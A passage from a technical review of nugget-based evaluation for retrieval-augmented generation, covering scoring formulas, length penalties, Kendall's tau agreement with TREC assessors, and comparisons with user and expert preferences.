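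Without human labels for these answers, we cannot tell which judge was more accurate. A nugget score is therefore hard to interpret unless the judge is named, and scores from different judges are not comparable even if the questions and lists are identical.

### Turning labels into a score

A scoring formula has to settle two questions that the labels leave open, namely how much a partial match is worth and how much an okay nugget is worth. Pradeep and colleagues give partial matches nothing and report two versions of nugget recall:

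strict recall over all nuggets = nuggets with full support / all nuggets

strict recall over vital nuggets = vital nuggets with full support / all vital nuggets

The second was the main score for TREC's 2024 track. A system's overall score is the unweighted average over all questions, so a single vital nugget affects it more when the list has four vital nuggets than when it has thirteen.

In the triangle-trade example from the start, the four vital nuggets are labeled support, no support, partial support and support, and the okay nugget is labeled partial support. Strict recall is 2/4 = 0.50 over the vital nuggets and 2/5 = 0.40 over all five.

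Ma and colleagues give credit for partial matches and okay nuggets, but at a discount. Each nugget has a weight of 1 if it is vital and 0.5 if it is okay. Each label earns a credit of 1 for support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. The score is then a weighted average:

weighted recall = sum of (weight × credit) / sum of weights

In the example, the vital nuggets contribute 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the okay nugget contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The weights add up to 4.5, so the score is 2.75 / 4.5 = 0.61.

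Disagreements between people and GPT-4o affect the strict and weighted scores differently. Changing GPT-4o's debatable partial label for the firearms nugget to full support would raise strict vital recall from 0.50 to 0.75 but weighted recall only from 0.61 to 0.72. If a stricter judge changed the label to no support, the strict score would stay the same and the weighted score would fall to 0.50. Since GPT-4o and the assessors differed so much in their use of the partial label, a strict score depends heavily on how complete a match the judge requires for full support.

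A weighted score also has more possible values. With four vital nuggets, strict vital recall can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so different answers will often tie, and the policy can't learn to prefer one tied answer over another. Partial credit breaks some of these ties, but if the judge applies the label inconsistently, some of the new score differences may be noise.

Wang and colleagues have a third formula, which puts the required points first. While any required point is missing, the score is

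0.8 × (required points covered / all required points)

and once the answer covers all of them, it is

0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / all optional points)

In the example, if vital nuggets are the required points and a partial match counts as missing, the score is 0.8 × 2/4 = 0.40. The okay nugget wouldn't add to the score even with full support, because two vital nuggets are missing. With this formula, an answer can't score above 0.8 if the list has no optional points. This doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same question, but it lowers the average for a set of questions that includes such lists.

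Putting required points first is meant to stop an answer from making up for missing essentials with extras. The full triangle-trade list, with nine vital and six okay nuggets, shows how much difference this can make. Suppose one answer contains eight of the vital nuggets and all six okay ones, and another contains only the nine vital ones.

| Score | Eight vital and six okay nuggets | Nine vital nuggets only |
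|---|---|---|
| Strict recall, all nuggets | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Weighted recall | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Strict recall, vital nuggets | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Required-first score | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The first answer does much better on the first two scores and worse on the other two. Many readers would probably prefer it, since it leaves out one fact and adds six. They might not if the missing fact were that the rulers sold slaves to Europeans at all. The required-first score depends on accurate vital labels, and GPT-4o labels far more nuggets vital than assessors do. If it wrongly labels one minor nugget vital, an answer without that nugget gets no credit for okay nuggets.

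### Penalties for length

None of these formulas accounts for answer length, so a system in the 2024 track could use all 400 allowed words without a penalty. The original method's length penalty came from a pilot study described in Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*.

Voorhees shows why assessors could not count every fact in a response with a line about the actor Christopher Reeve, "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". The line could count as one fact about a film role, or as separate facts about the day, the channel, the film and its being a remake.

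Under the penalty, an answer gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, whether vital or okay. If the answer is no longer than its allowance, its precision is 1. If it is longer, the official formula is

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

which simplifies to the allowance divided by the length. An answer twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 0.5.

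An okay nugget can't raise recall, but it adds 100 characters to the length allowance, so stating it in 100 characters or fewer doesn't lower the score. In the Reeve example, the response contained two of the three vital nuggets and one okay nugget, that he had become an activist. Its recall was 2/3, and its allowance was 300 characters.

The F-measure combines the two:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

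The constant β sets how much more recall matters than precision. Voorhees set it to 5 in the pilot and called the value arbitrary, though it reflected the assessors' emphasis on content and the crudeness of length as a measure of precision. The 2003 track kept this value. According to Lin and Demner-Fushman, it turned out to favour recall too heavily, and NIST lowered it to 3 for 2004. Voorhees's overview of the 2004 track confirms that value and the allowance of 100 characters.

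The choice of β can change which system ranks first. One of the eight systems in the pilot gave answers that averaged 936 characters, and another gave answers that averaged 165. With β at 5, the system with longer answers ranked first and the other ranked fourth. When Voorhees recalculated the scores with lower values of β, the system with shorter answers moved into first place. The assessors' overall impressions, recorded before anyone made a list of nuggets, favoured the system with longer answers.

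*Insider Knowledge* uses a simpler measure of concision:

nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences in the answer

Density is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure completeness. An answer consisting of one sentence with one nugget has a density of 1, however much it leaves out. A writer can also raise density by joining short sentences into long ones, which would not work if length were counted in characters. Density is useful alongside recall because it indicates how much text the reader has to get through for each fact.

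### What happens when the answer gets longer

Suppose the triangle-trade answer has ten sentences and 1,000 characters without spaces, or roughly 200 words. Counting only full matches, it contains two vital nuggets, so its allowance is 200 characters and its precision is 200 / 1,000 = 0.20. With recall at 0.50 and β at 5, the F-measure is 26 × 0.20 × 0.50 / (25 × 0.20 + 0.50) = 0.47. Density is two nuggets divided by ten sentences, or 0.20.

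Now suppose the system doubles its answer to about 400 words, the most TREC allowed in 2024. In one version, none of the ten new sentences contains a nugget from the list. In the other, one of them adds the missing vital nugget, that African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves, and the other nine are padding.

| Score | Original answer | Ten sentences of padding | Nine of padding and one new vital nugget |
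|---|---|---|---|
| Strict recall, vital nuggets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Strict recall, all nuggets | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weighted recall | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Required-first score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| F-measure, β = 5 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| F-measure, β = 3 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Nugget density | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Padding leaves all four kinds of recall unchanged. Doubling the answer's length with padding halves its density but lowers the F-measure by only 0.04 when β is 5. The example uses only five of the list's 15 nuggets, so the actual answer would probably have a larger length allowance and a higher F-measure, but padding would still affect each score in the same direction.

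In the last column, every score except density, including both versions of the F-measure, is higher than for the original answer. Even with a length penalty, adding ten sentences can raise the score when nine are useless and one contains a vital fact. A system without access to the list therefore has an incentive to write more, because some of the extra text may match.

Neither the length penalty nor density measures whether padding is true. Ten invented sentences would give the same figures as ten true but irrelevant ones of the same length.

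## Testing automatic scores against human assessors

An automatic nugget score can replace a human one if both lead to the same conclusions about which answers are better. Researchers usually test this on whole systems, ranking them once by the automatic scores and once by the assessors' scores, then measuring how similar the two rankings are. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, which Lin and Demner-Fushman used for POURPRE.

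### Kendall's τ

To calculate τ, take every pair of systems and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose the assessors rank four systems A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Four systems make six pairs. Five pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one, B and C, is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If the judge had ranked them C, A, B, D, two pairs would be reversed and τ would be (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Completely opposite rankings would give −1.

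If there are no ties, the share of system pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ) / 2. A τ of 0.8 means one pair in ten is in the wrong order, and a τ of 0.6 means one in five. Because τ depends only on the order of the scores, a judge that scored every system 0.1 too high would still have a τ of 1.

### The TREC 2024 results

Pradeep and colleagues compared 45 runs (each one system's full set of answers), or 990 pairs of runs, on the 56 questions that NIST's assessors had graded. In the fully automatic condition, GPT-4o graded the passages, wrote the nugget lists and matched the answers to them. For comparison, assessors matched the same answers by hand, using edited lists for 36 questions and manually written lists for the other 20.

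With strict recall over vital nuggets, the system-level τ was 0.887 against the edited lists and 0.727 against the handwritten ones. Ignoring ties, about 56 pairs of systems were in the wrong order with the edited lists and 135 with the handwritten ones. Strict recall over all nuggets gave slightly higher values, 0.901 and 0.758.

Some of the difference between 0.887 and 0.727 comes from the number of questions. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the questions with edited lists, τ fell to 0.826. The remaining gap of about 0.10 may come from the assessors anchoring on GPT-4o's drafts.

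GPT-4o and the assessors agreed much less on how to rank the 45 answers to a single question. Averaged over all questions, τ was 0.490 with the edited lists, so they disagreed about roughly one pair of answers in four, compared with one pair in 18 at system level. Across both kinds of list and both versions of strict recall, the question-level averages ranged from 0.360 to 0.539. Pradeep and colleagues concluded that the method was inadequate for debugging individual answers.

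The question-level figure rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o matched answers to the assessors' edited lists instead of its own, which cut the disagreement from about one pair in four to one in six. Roughly a third of the disagreement about individual answers therefore came from the choice of facts. The rest remained even when GPT-4o and the assessors checked for the same facts.

A third calculation pooled every answer to every question. For the edited lists, τ was only 0.328 with full automation and 0.599 with automatic matching alone. Pooling adds comparisons between answers to different questions, and an answer may score lower only because its question has a nugget list that is harder to satisfy. A developer who keeps only answers with a nugget score above 0.5, for example, relies on such comparisons.

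### Why averages hide errors

The edited lists had about nine vital nuggets each, so one wrong label moves an answer's strict vital score by 1/9, or about 0.11. The same mistake moves the system's average over 36 questions by only 0.003.

A judge can be unreliable on individual answers and still rank systems reliably if its errors are random. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.11 for each answer. If two answers truly differ by one vital nugget, which is also worth 0.11, the judge will put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. If two systems truly differ by an average of 0.11 over 36 questions, it will put them in the wrong order about once in 100,000 comparisons.

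Averaging over questions cancels only errors that go in both directions. If a judge overrates long answers, a system that writes long answers gains on every question, and adding questions doesn't remove the advantage. This bias may not show up in the system-level τ if the better systems also write longer answers.

Large differences between systems also make them easier to rank. In the 2025 RAG track, the assessors' average scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.39, and even a crude judge should be able to tell the systems at the top of that range from those at the bottom.

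### How far assessors agree with each other

A question-level τ of 0.490 would be more impressive if the τ between two human assessors were only 0.6 than if it were 0.9. Agreement between assessors can't be calculated from the 2024 study because each question had only one. In 2004, assessors sometimes graded the same text differently when it appeared in identical runs, but those runs weren't a planned test of agreement.

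In their 2006 work on nugget pyramids, Lin and Demner-Fushman traced some of the instability in nugget scores to the split between vital and okay nuggets. Only vital nuggets counted toward recall, so the median score across all runs was zero for many questions, which made the systems hard to tell apart. In 2007, Hoa Trang Dang and Jimmy Lin studied the first large evaluation to use pyramids. They found that combining several assessors' judgments of nugget importance made the results more stable and separated systems better, with little extra work.

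A 2007 study by Jimmy Lin and Pengyi Zhang examined matching instead, using answer strings from TREC's 2006 evaluation that assessors had independently graded twice. They used the differences between the two sets of grades to simulate how assessors behave and to estimate how much a system's score might vary because of those differences alone. All of this work concerned older systems and shorter answers, so it does not establish a level of human agreement against which to judge the 2024 figure.

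The number of questions needed depends on the conclusion to be drawn. Voorhees found that even 50 questions could not reliably separate two systems whose scores differed by less than 0.1. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that ten questions are enough for a good correlation between automatic and human rankings. These figures are compatible, because ten questions may be enough to show that two methods produce broadly similar rankings but still leave the order of two close systems uncertain.

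### The 2025 RAG track

TREC's second RAG track replaced short queries with requests of several sentences. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, four models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Qwen3 model and GPT-OSS-120B) drafted nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merged the drafts and matched the answers to the nuggets. For 22 requests, NIST's assessors edited the nugget lists and also matched answers from 20 of the runs by hand.

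Strict vital recall followed the 2024 pattern. Agreement with the assessors was weakest when models did everything, higher when people graded the passages, and strongest when GPT-4.1 only matched answers to the edited lists. In that last condition, 14 of the 190 pairs of runs are in opposite orders in the published averages, which gives a τ of about 0.83. The value is approximate because the averages are rounded to two decimals.

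Less automation did not improve agreement on every measure. The track also reported how many parts of a request an answer covered, counting a part as covered if the answer fully contained at least one of its nuggets. For this measure, system-level agreement was lower with edited lists and automatic matching than with automatic lists built from passages that people had graded.

On the same edited lists, every run also scored higher with GPT-4.1's labels than with the assessors', a difference that τ doesn't measure. The published averages for the 20 runs were 0.34 with GPT-4.1's labels and 0.25 with the assessors'. In 2024, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors about full matches. The models, requests and assessors' decisions all changed between the two years, so it is unclear why the direction reversed. Given this reversal, a developer can't correct for a judge's strictness with a figure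 from an earlier evaluation.

### DoGMaTiQ and the RAGTIME track

The RAGTIME track provides a harder test, in which systems wrote English reports from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. According to Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, assessors wrote an average of 16 nugget questions for each request. They then checked 24,399 report sentences against these questions and found at least one nugget in 9,485.

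Li and colleagues tested DoGMaTiQ on this track and the earlier NeuCLIR pilot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the candidate questions, Llama 3.3 70B refined them, and Auto-ARGUE then matched reports to the questions. Lawrie and colleagues produced the track's own automatic scores by running Auto-ARGUE with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

The table gives the system-level τ between each automatic ranking and the official one, for which people wrote the nuggets and matched the reports.

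| Nuggets that Auto-ARGUE used | NeuCLIR 2024 | RAGTIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by assessors | 0.630 | 0.578 |
| Chosen by DoGMaTiQ | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| 20 random DoGMaTiQ candidates | 0.552 | 0.372 |

Scoring with DoGMaTiQ's list put about a quarter of the RAGTIME pairs in the wrong order. Using the assessors' own list still put about a fifth in the wrong order, so most of the disagreement came from matching. Choosing the questions carefully helped a lot on RAGTIME but hardly at all on NeuCLIR.

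Li and colleagues also report a τ of 0.734 for RAGTIME, but this compares DoGMaTiQ's list with the human list when Auto-ARGUE does the matching for both. This is a reasonable test of the list, but it can't detect mistakes that Auto-ARGUE makes with either list, so 0.505 is the better estimate of how well the whole automatic procedure agrees with people. When Llama wrote the candidate questions instead of Claude, τ fell from 0.734 to 0.319, partly because ten nugget-based systems also used Llama and received inflated scores.

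Matching may have been harder here than in the RAG track because RAGTIME gives credit for a nugget only if the sentence's citations support it. Even the official scores rely partly on a model to judge support, because an accident in distributing the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 support judgments undone and Lawrie and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to fill them in. On 1,000 pairs that assessors had judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. The coordinators agreed with the assessors to a similar degree when they checked a small sample themselves, so the human labels were noisy as well.

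Results can also change when the method seems to be the same. Li and colleagues repeated an earlier Auto-ARGUE experiment on NeuCLIR and got a τ of 0.63, compared with 0.73 in the original. After talking to the original researchers, they attributed the drop to random variation in the model's output and to later, stricter versions of Auto-ARGUE. A difference of a few hundredths between two judges is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

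### Similar rankings from very different judges

In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) released a common test for automatic judges, using runs from three TREC 2025 tracks. It can compare nugget methods with judges that work without a nugget list. The table gives each method's system-level τ with RAGTIME's nugget coverage, the share of nuggets that a report contains and supports with citations.

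| Method | Judge model | τ | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grade on up to 20 nugget questions | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.70 | Dietz and colleagues |
| One relevance grade from 0 to 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | Farzi and colleagues |
| One relevance grade from 0 to 3 | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.67 | Farzi and colleagues |
| One relevance grade from 1 to 5 | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.69 | Tran and colleagues |
| Five-item checklist | GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | Tran and colleagues |
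| Word overlap and length | none | 0.38 | Farzi and colleagues |
| Number of characters | none | 0.21 | Tran and colleagues |

The first row is PrefNugget, which derives questions from what a better answer has and a worse one lacks. The rows from Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, are judges that students each designed for a university course. Some of these judges never check nuggets, but they predict how the systems rank by nugget coverage about as well as PrefNugget does. A high system-level τ is therefore weak evidence that a judge's verdicts on particular facts are correct.

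PrefNugget's scoring method is another reason for caution. GPT-OSS-120B grades an answer from 0 to 5 on each question, and the answer's score is either the average or the highest grade. Dietz and colleagues found that the highest grade often reproduced the official rankings best. Under that method, an answer that deals perfectly with one question scores as well as one that deals perfectly with all 20. This can work for ranking existing systems, because a system that answers one question well on most topics is probably good at the others too. It would be a poor reward, because the policy could get full marks by answering a single question.

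A detailed nugget list can still help with ranking, though the results depend on the track. In the DRAGUN track, systems wrote reports to help readers judge whether a news article was trustworthy. A prompt asking for one overall grade reached a τ of 0.40 with Llama and 0.43 with Qwen, while the measure built from word overlap and length reached 0.53. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports 0.872 on DRAGUN reports for a judge that used the assessors' own rubrics, instructions and some labelled examples. The figure was 0.678 for the track's other task, writing questions that a reader should ask about an article. The judge with the rubrics had much more human guidance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list.

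The reference rankings in this shared test also rest only partly on human judgments. Tran and colleagues describe the RAGTIME reference as mostly the output of Auto-ARGUE, with very few preliminary human judgments. The test ranks 51 runs for the RAG track, but assessors had matched nuggets by hand for only some of them. Some of the agreement in the table above is therefore between models, and PrefNugget's 0.70 isn't directly comparable with the 0.505 that DoGMaTiQ reached against human assessors.

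Tran and colleagues also entered their judges in a challenge whose reference ranking came from NIST's manual annotations and gave more weight to citations. The checklist's τ was only 0.30 there. Their best entry only checked whether cited documents supported the sentences that cited them. It reached 0.56, although it had reached only 0.25 for nugget coverage. PrefNugget's scores for answers also had no correlation with RAGTIME's measure of citation support (τ = −0.01). Agreement about which facts a report contains is poor evidence of whether its citations support them.

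TREC Auto-Judge should provide newer results from human assessors. It set a deadline in autumn 2026 for automatic judges' rankings of that year's systems, and the organisers scheduled the comparison with manual assessments for after the 2026 conference, so the latest results still concern systems from 2025.

### Telling the best systems apart

A ranking that includes many weak systems can make a judge look better than it is. Li and colleagues cite Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, who reanalysed a comparison of manual and automatic relevance assessments and found that τ was 0.89 for all 75 systems but 0.51 for the top 20.

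Farzi and colleagues address this with a version of τ that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. With this version, their best judge's τ dropped from 0.507 to 0.333 for the RAG track's strict vital score. For RAGTIME's nugget coverage, the best judge's τ dropped from 0.691 to 0.466. That judge's Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.935. A few very weak systems can produce a high Pearson correlation even if a judge often ranks the good ones in the wrong order.

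DoGMaTiQ held up better in a related test, in which Li and colleagues kept only the run that each RAGTIME team had given the highest priority. This left 12 runs, and τ rose from 0.734 to 0.748. The reference was again the human list with Auto-ARGUE's matching. The test shows that DoGMaTiQ's result does not depend on a large number of weak or repeated runs, but it doesn't show that the method can separate the very best systems, because a team's preferred run may not be among the best in the track.

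Most of the weaker lists did better on these 12 runs than on all 59. For random questions from Llama, τ rose from 0.366 to 0.515. Li and colleagues suggest that many teams had submitted several nearly identical systems, which were hard to tell apart using the weaker lists.

### What this means for rewards

Group-relative training depends on the order of answers to the same question, so the relevant figure for the 2024 judge is 0.490, or 0.662 with a human-edited nugget list, rather than 0.887. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, since the TREC studies tested rankings of submitted systems and did not train any models.

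The figure for training could well be lower. The 45 answers to each TREC question came from different systems, some much better than others, while a policy's answers all come from one model and may contain nearly the same facts. Weaker lists had trouble with near-identical RAGTIME runs, which also suggests a lower figure. But answers from one model are probably similar in style and length, so a judge would have fewer chances to favour one for those reasons.

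When the answers in a group are close, group-relative training can turn a small judging error into a large training signal. Suppose the policy writes four answers that each contain five of nine vital nuggets, and the judge misses one nugget in the last answer. The first three score 0.56 and the last scores 0.44. All four should have an advantage of zero, but the algorithm divides by the group's small standard deviation, so the first three get about +0.6 and the last gets −1.7. In the earlier example, an answer whose recall really was 0.2 below the group's mean got only −1.4.

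A developer needs to know which answers the judge gets wrong as well as its question-level τ, because a judge that makes mistakes at random could have the same τ as one that regularly misses facts in short answers. The most direct test would be to have people label several of the policy's answers to each question, then compare the judge's ranking and labels with theirs.

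## Testing nugget scores against what readers find informative

The TREC comparisons tested whether a language model can do an assessor's job. NIST's assessors also worked from lists of facts, so close agreement with them shows that a model can automate the procedure, but not that the procedure measures how informative an answer is. If a list leaves out something that readers care about, the assessors and the model will both miss it and still agree. Finding such gaps requires judgements from people who read the answers without a list.

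### What makes an answer informative

An informative answer gives a particular reader correct facts that they need, did not already know and can understand. Nugget scores measure some of these qualities better than others.

| Part of informativeness | What it means | Does a nugget list register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The answer includes the facts that bear on the question | Yes, for facts on the list |
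| Importance to the asker | These are the facts this person needs | Only through the vital and okay labels |
| Novelty | The person did not already know them | No |
| Correctness | What the answer states is true | Only for facts on the list |
| Ease of use | The person can find and understand the facts | No |

A history student who asks about the triangle trade probably already knows that African rulers sold captives to Europeans. Including that vital nugget raises an answer's score but teaches the student nothing new. A false statement lowers the score only if it concerns a listed fact, and an answer could contain all nine vital nuggets in an order that no reader could follow.

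### Nugget scores and votes in Search Arena

The largest comparison of nugget scores with readers' preferences uses votes from a public website. On the site, described in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous systems that can search the web, and votes for one or for a tie. Because the voter asked the question, the vote can reflect what they wanted to know.

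Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, applied AutoNuggetizer to an early release of about 7,000 of these contests, known as battles. They kept the 5,103 battles with a single question and reply, since a vote on a longer conversation doesn't show which reply the user liked. Five were later excluded for technical reasons.

To make the lists, they downloaded the web pages that the systems had used, cut them into ten-sentence passages and retrieved the 50 passages closest to each question. GPT-4.1 read these passages together with both competing answers and wrote an average of 12.5 nuggets per battle. It then checked each answer against the list. The score counted vital and okay nuggets equally and gave credit for partial matches, because strict vital recall was too harsh when a list had few nuggets.

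The answer that the voter chose tended to have the higher score, and the difference between the two answers' scores clustered around zero when the voter called a tie. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the score differences in three groups of battles (A wins, B wins and ties). The test's statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. It was between 0.205 and 0.313 for the three pairs of groups, with p-values of 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ or lower. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation for the relation between scores and votes, but the distributions still overlap heavily.

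They counted a battle as a tie if the two nugget scores were within 0.07 of each other. The scores favoured model A in 938 of the 1,714 battles where voters preferred it (54.7%), and model B in 924 of the 1,761 where voters preferred it (52.5%). On the same data, they also had GPT-4.1 choose the better answer in each pair without a nugget list. The table combines the battles that A and B won, and its last row is what remains after subtracting the other two rows from the total.

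| Verdict when the voter chose a winner | Nugget scores | GPT-4.1 without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 1,862 (53.6%) | 2,298 (66.1%) |
| Opposite winner | 817 (23.5%) | 1,102 (31.7%) |
| Tie | 796 (22.9%) | about 75 (2.2%) |

The nugget scores matched 54% of these votes. With three possible verdicts, a method that declared ties as often as the nugget scores did, and otherwise picked a winner at random, would have matched about 39%. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues call their result remarkable, given that nugget scores measure only one of the many factors that could sway a voter.

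The plain judge picked both the voter's winner and the loser more often, because it almost never declared a tie. In battles where the method and the voter both chose a winner, the nugget scores matched the vote 69.5% of the time, while the judge matched it 67.6% of the time. This comparison favours the nugget scores because it leaves out the close battles in which they tie. With every tie broken at random, the nugget scores would match about 65% of the votes and the judge about 67%. The nugget list therefore predicts votes about as well as asking the model which answer is better, with the advantage that a developer can see which facts made the difference.

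The results for ties are less informative. Voters called 20.5% of the battles ties between acceptable answers. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.07 because it brought the nugget verdicts on these battles closest to an even split between A, B and a tie, so by design the scores matched only about a third of the voters' ties. In another 11.4% of battles, the voter called both answers bad. A score difference cannot show this, since two bad answers can be as close in score as two good ones.

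Adding web content made almost no difference. When GPT-4.1 wrote the nuggets from the two answers alone, the scores matched 54.8% of the votes for A and 52.4% of those for B, although the tie threshold had to rise to 0.1 because the lists were shorter. This is convenient when pages are unavailable, but the lists are very different from TREC's, which come from source passages. A nugget taken from one of the competing answers may be false, and that answer still gets credit for it. A longer answer also supplies more candidate nuggets, all of which it contains. The study is therefore better evidence about using nuggets to compare the content of two answers than about scoring answers against a list written beforehand from sources.

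### Why votes and scores disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the same difference in content can count as a win or a tie, depending on how many nuggets GPT-4.1 wrote. On a list of 12 nuggets, one extra full match adds 0.083 to the score, which is enough to win a battle. On a list of 20, it adds 0.05, which results in a tie. On a list of five, a single partial match adds 0.1 and decides the result.

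Vague questions also cause nugget scores to disagree with users' preferences. One user typed only "Potatoes". One system wrote about the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other about varieties and ways to cook them. The first answer scored higher on nuggets, but the user preferred the second. Both were relevant, and someone writing a nugget list could not have known from the query which facts this user wanted.

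Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues looked for a general pattern by having GPT-4.1 classify the questions. The score and the vote gave opposite winners in 19% of battles over ambiguous questions and 15% of battles over knowledge-intensive ones. Only 196 questions were ambiguous, so the four-point gap could easily be chance. Knowledge-intensive questions, for which a list of facts makes most sense, had the highest agreement on the winner, at 58.8% when A won and 55.7% when B won.

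Voters also respond to things that no nugget describes. Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses. Answers with more citations did better, and so did answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media. Answers that cited Wikipedia did worse, perhaps because its long articles often lack the latest news or don't address the exact question. A voter who notices an error may also reject the answer with higher recall, while a voter who doesn't know the subject may be impressed by it.

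The votes are also too inconsistent for any method to match them all. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 battles, and the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. Nugget scores agreed with the votes at a similar rate, 69.5%, but that figure comes from different battles and excludes those that were close by nugget score.

### Length as a common cause

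Answer length could explain part of the agreement between votes and nugget scores, because both tend to rise with length. In Miroyan and colleagues' model, length had a coefficient of 0.334, compared with 0.209 for the number of citations. The length coefficient was only 0.156 for simple factual questions, where readers have less use for a long answer.

Pradeep and colleagues found that longer answers also tended to get higher nugget scores at TREC, measured by strict vital recall. Their first results from 2024 covered 45 runs on 21 questions. The six runs with the highest scores averaged between 288 and 328 words per answer, and no run that averaged fewer than 130 words scored above 0.43. Assessors matched the nuggets by hand, so a language model's bias toward long answers cannot explain the pattern.

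Length is a confounder if it separately raises an answer's nugget score and its chance of winning votes, making the two look related. In the extreme case, voters could choose the longer answer without taking in any of its facts, and nugget scores would still predict their votes. But stating more facts also takes more space. If voters like long answers because of the facts in them, a statistical adjustment for length would remove part of a real effect.

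Comparing answers of similar length would help separate these explanations. In the TREC runs, nugget recall varies widely at a given length. Two runs averaged about 373 words, but one scored 0.55 and the other 0.40. A third scored 0.53 while averaging only 152 words. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues do not report how well nugget scores predict votes when both answers are about equally long, or how often the longer answer won. Without these figures, we can't tell how much of the 54.7% is due to facts.

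A model judge may favor longer answers more than people do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could predict which of two long answers people had preferred. In 419 cases where it was wrong, it picked the longer answer in 248. Comparing nugget scores with a model's choices instead of people's votes could therefore make length bias worse.

Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between nugget scores and Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades for comprehensiveness. They used 119 reports answering 50 English questions from DeepResearch Bench, which tests systems that research a topic and write a long report. Gemini assessed whether each report covered the key areas, gave an overall understanding and left out nothing important.

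That is close to a definition of coverage, the part of informativeness that a nugget list is built to measure. A correlation of 0.7 means the two scores share about half their variance (0.7² = 0.49), which is reasonable support for the nugget score as a measure of coverage. But no reader took part, and longer reports could have scored higher on both measures. The correlation also pools reports on different questions, so it doesn't show how well the scores rank several reports on the same question.

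### Comparisons with expert preferences

Two projects in 2026 compared rubric scores with people's preferences between research reports. Their rubrics include criteria such as depth and organisation as well as facts, so the projects test a broader version of nugget-based evaluation.

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues recruited 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree. Three experts read each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and the majority decided which was better. On the test pairs, a general rubric written by people for all questions agreed with the experts 48.8% of the time, slightly below chance. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question reached 60.8%, but GPT-5 reached 59.9% when it compared the reports without a rubric. Rubrics written by a smaller model trained on the experts' choices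 reached 65.7%.

Criteria written for the particular question were much better than general ones, but a strong model gained almost nothing by writing criteria before judging. Learning from preferences helped more, which suggests that the experts valued things that GPT-5's criteria left out.

These pairs were difficult because Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports per question and removed any with evident factual errors. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether experts mark reports down for mistakes. The experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of the pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for any automatic method. The real limit is probably higher, because the method has to predict the majority choice of three experts, which is more stable than any one expert's choice.

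*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found higher agreement on 80 pairs of reports, some of them far apart in quality. Scoring each report separately against a rubric gave the same preference as people in 77.5% of the pairs. A direct comparison by GPT-5.5 without the rubric agreed with people on 83.75%, and a combination of separate scoring and guided comparison agreed on 86.25%. With so few pairs, the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The combined method identified none of the seven pairs that people had called ties.

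Wu and colleagues then edited 40 reports to make them better, worse, or different but equally good, and had people confirm the results. Scoring reports separately detected only 6 of the 40 improvements, while the combined method detected 32. The separate scores covered the same criteria, including readability, so most of the difference probably came from comparing reports side by side. Nugget recall has the same disadvantage as separate scoring, since it also scores each answer alone. However, the edits seldom concerned missing content, and Wu and colleagues set the tie thresholds on the same examples they used for testing.

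### Whether preference is the right standard

When votes and nugget scores disagree, either could be wrong. One view is that preference is the wrong standard for information because most readers cannot check what they read. Miroyan and colleagues examined the citations in about 800 conversations, using a language model to decide whether each cited page supported its claim. In their model of votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones had nearly the same, 0.273. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These correlations don't prove that the citations swayed anyone, but the voters showed little sign of having opened the links.

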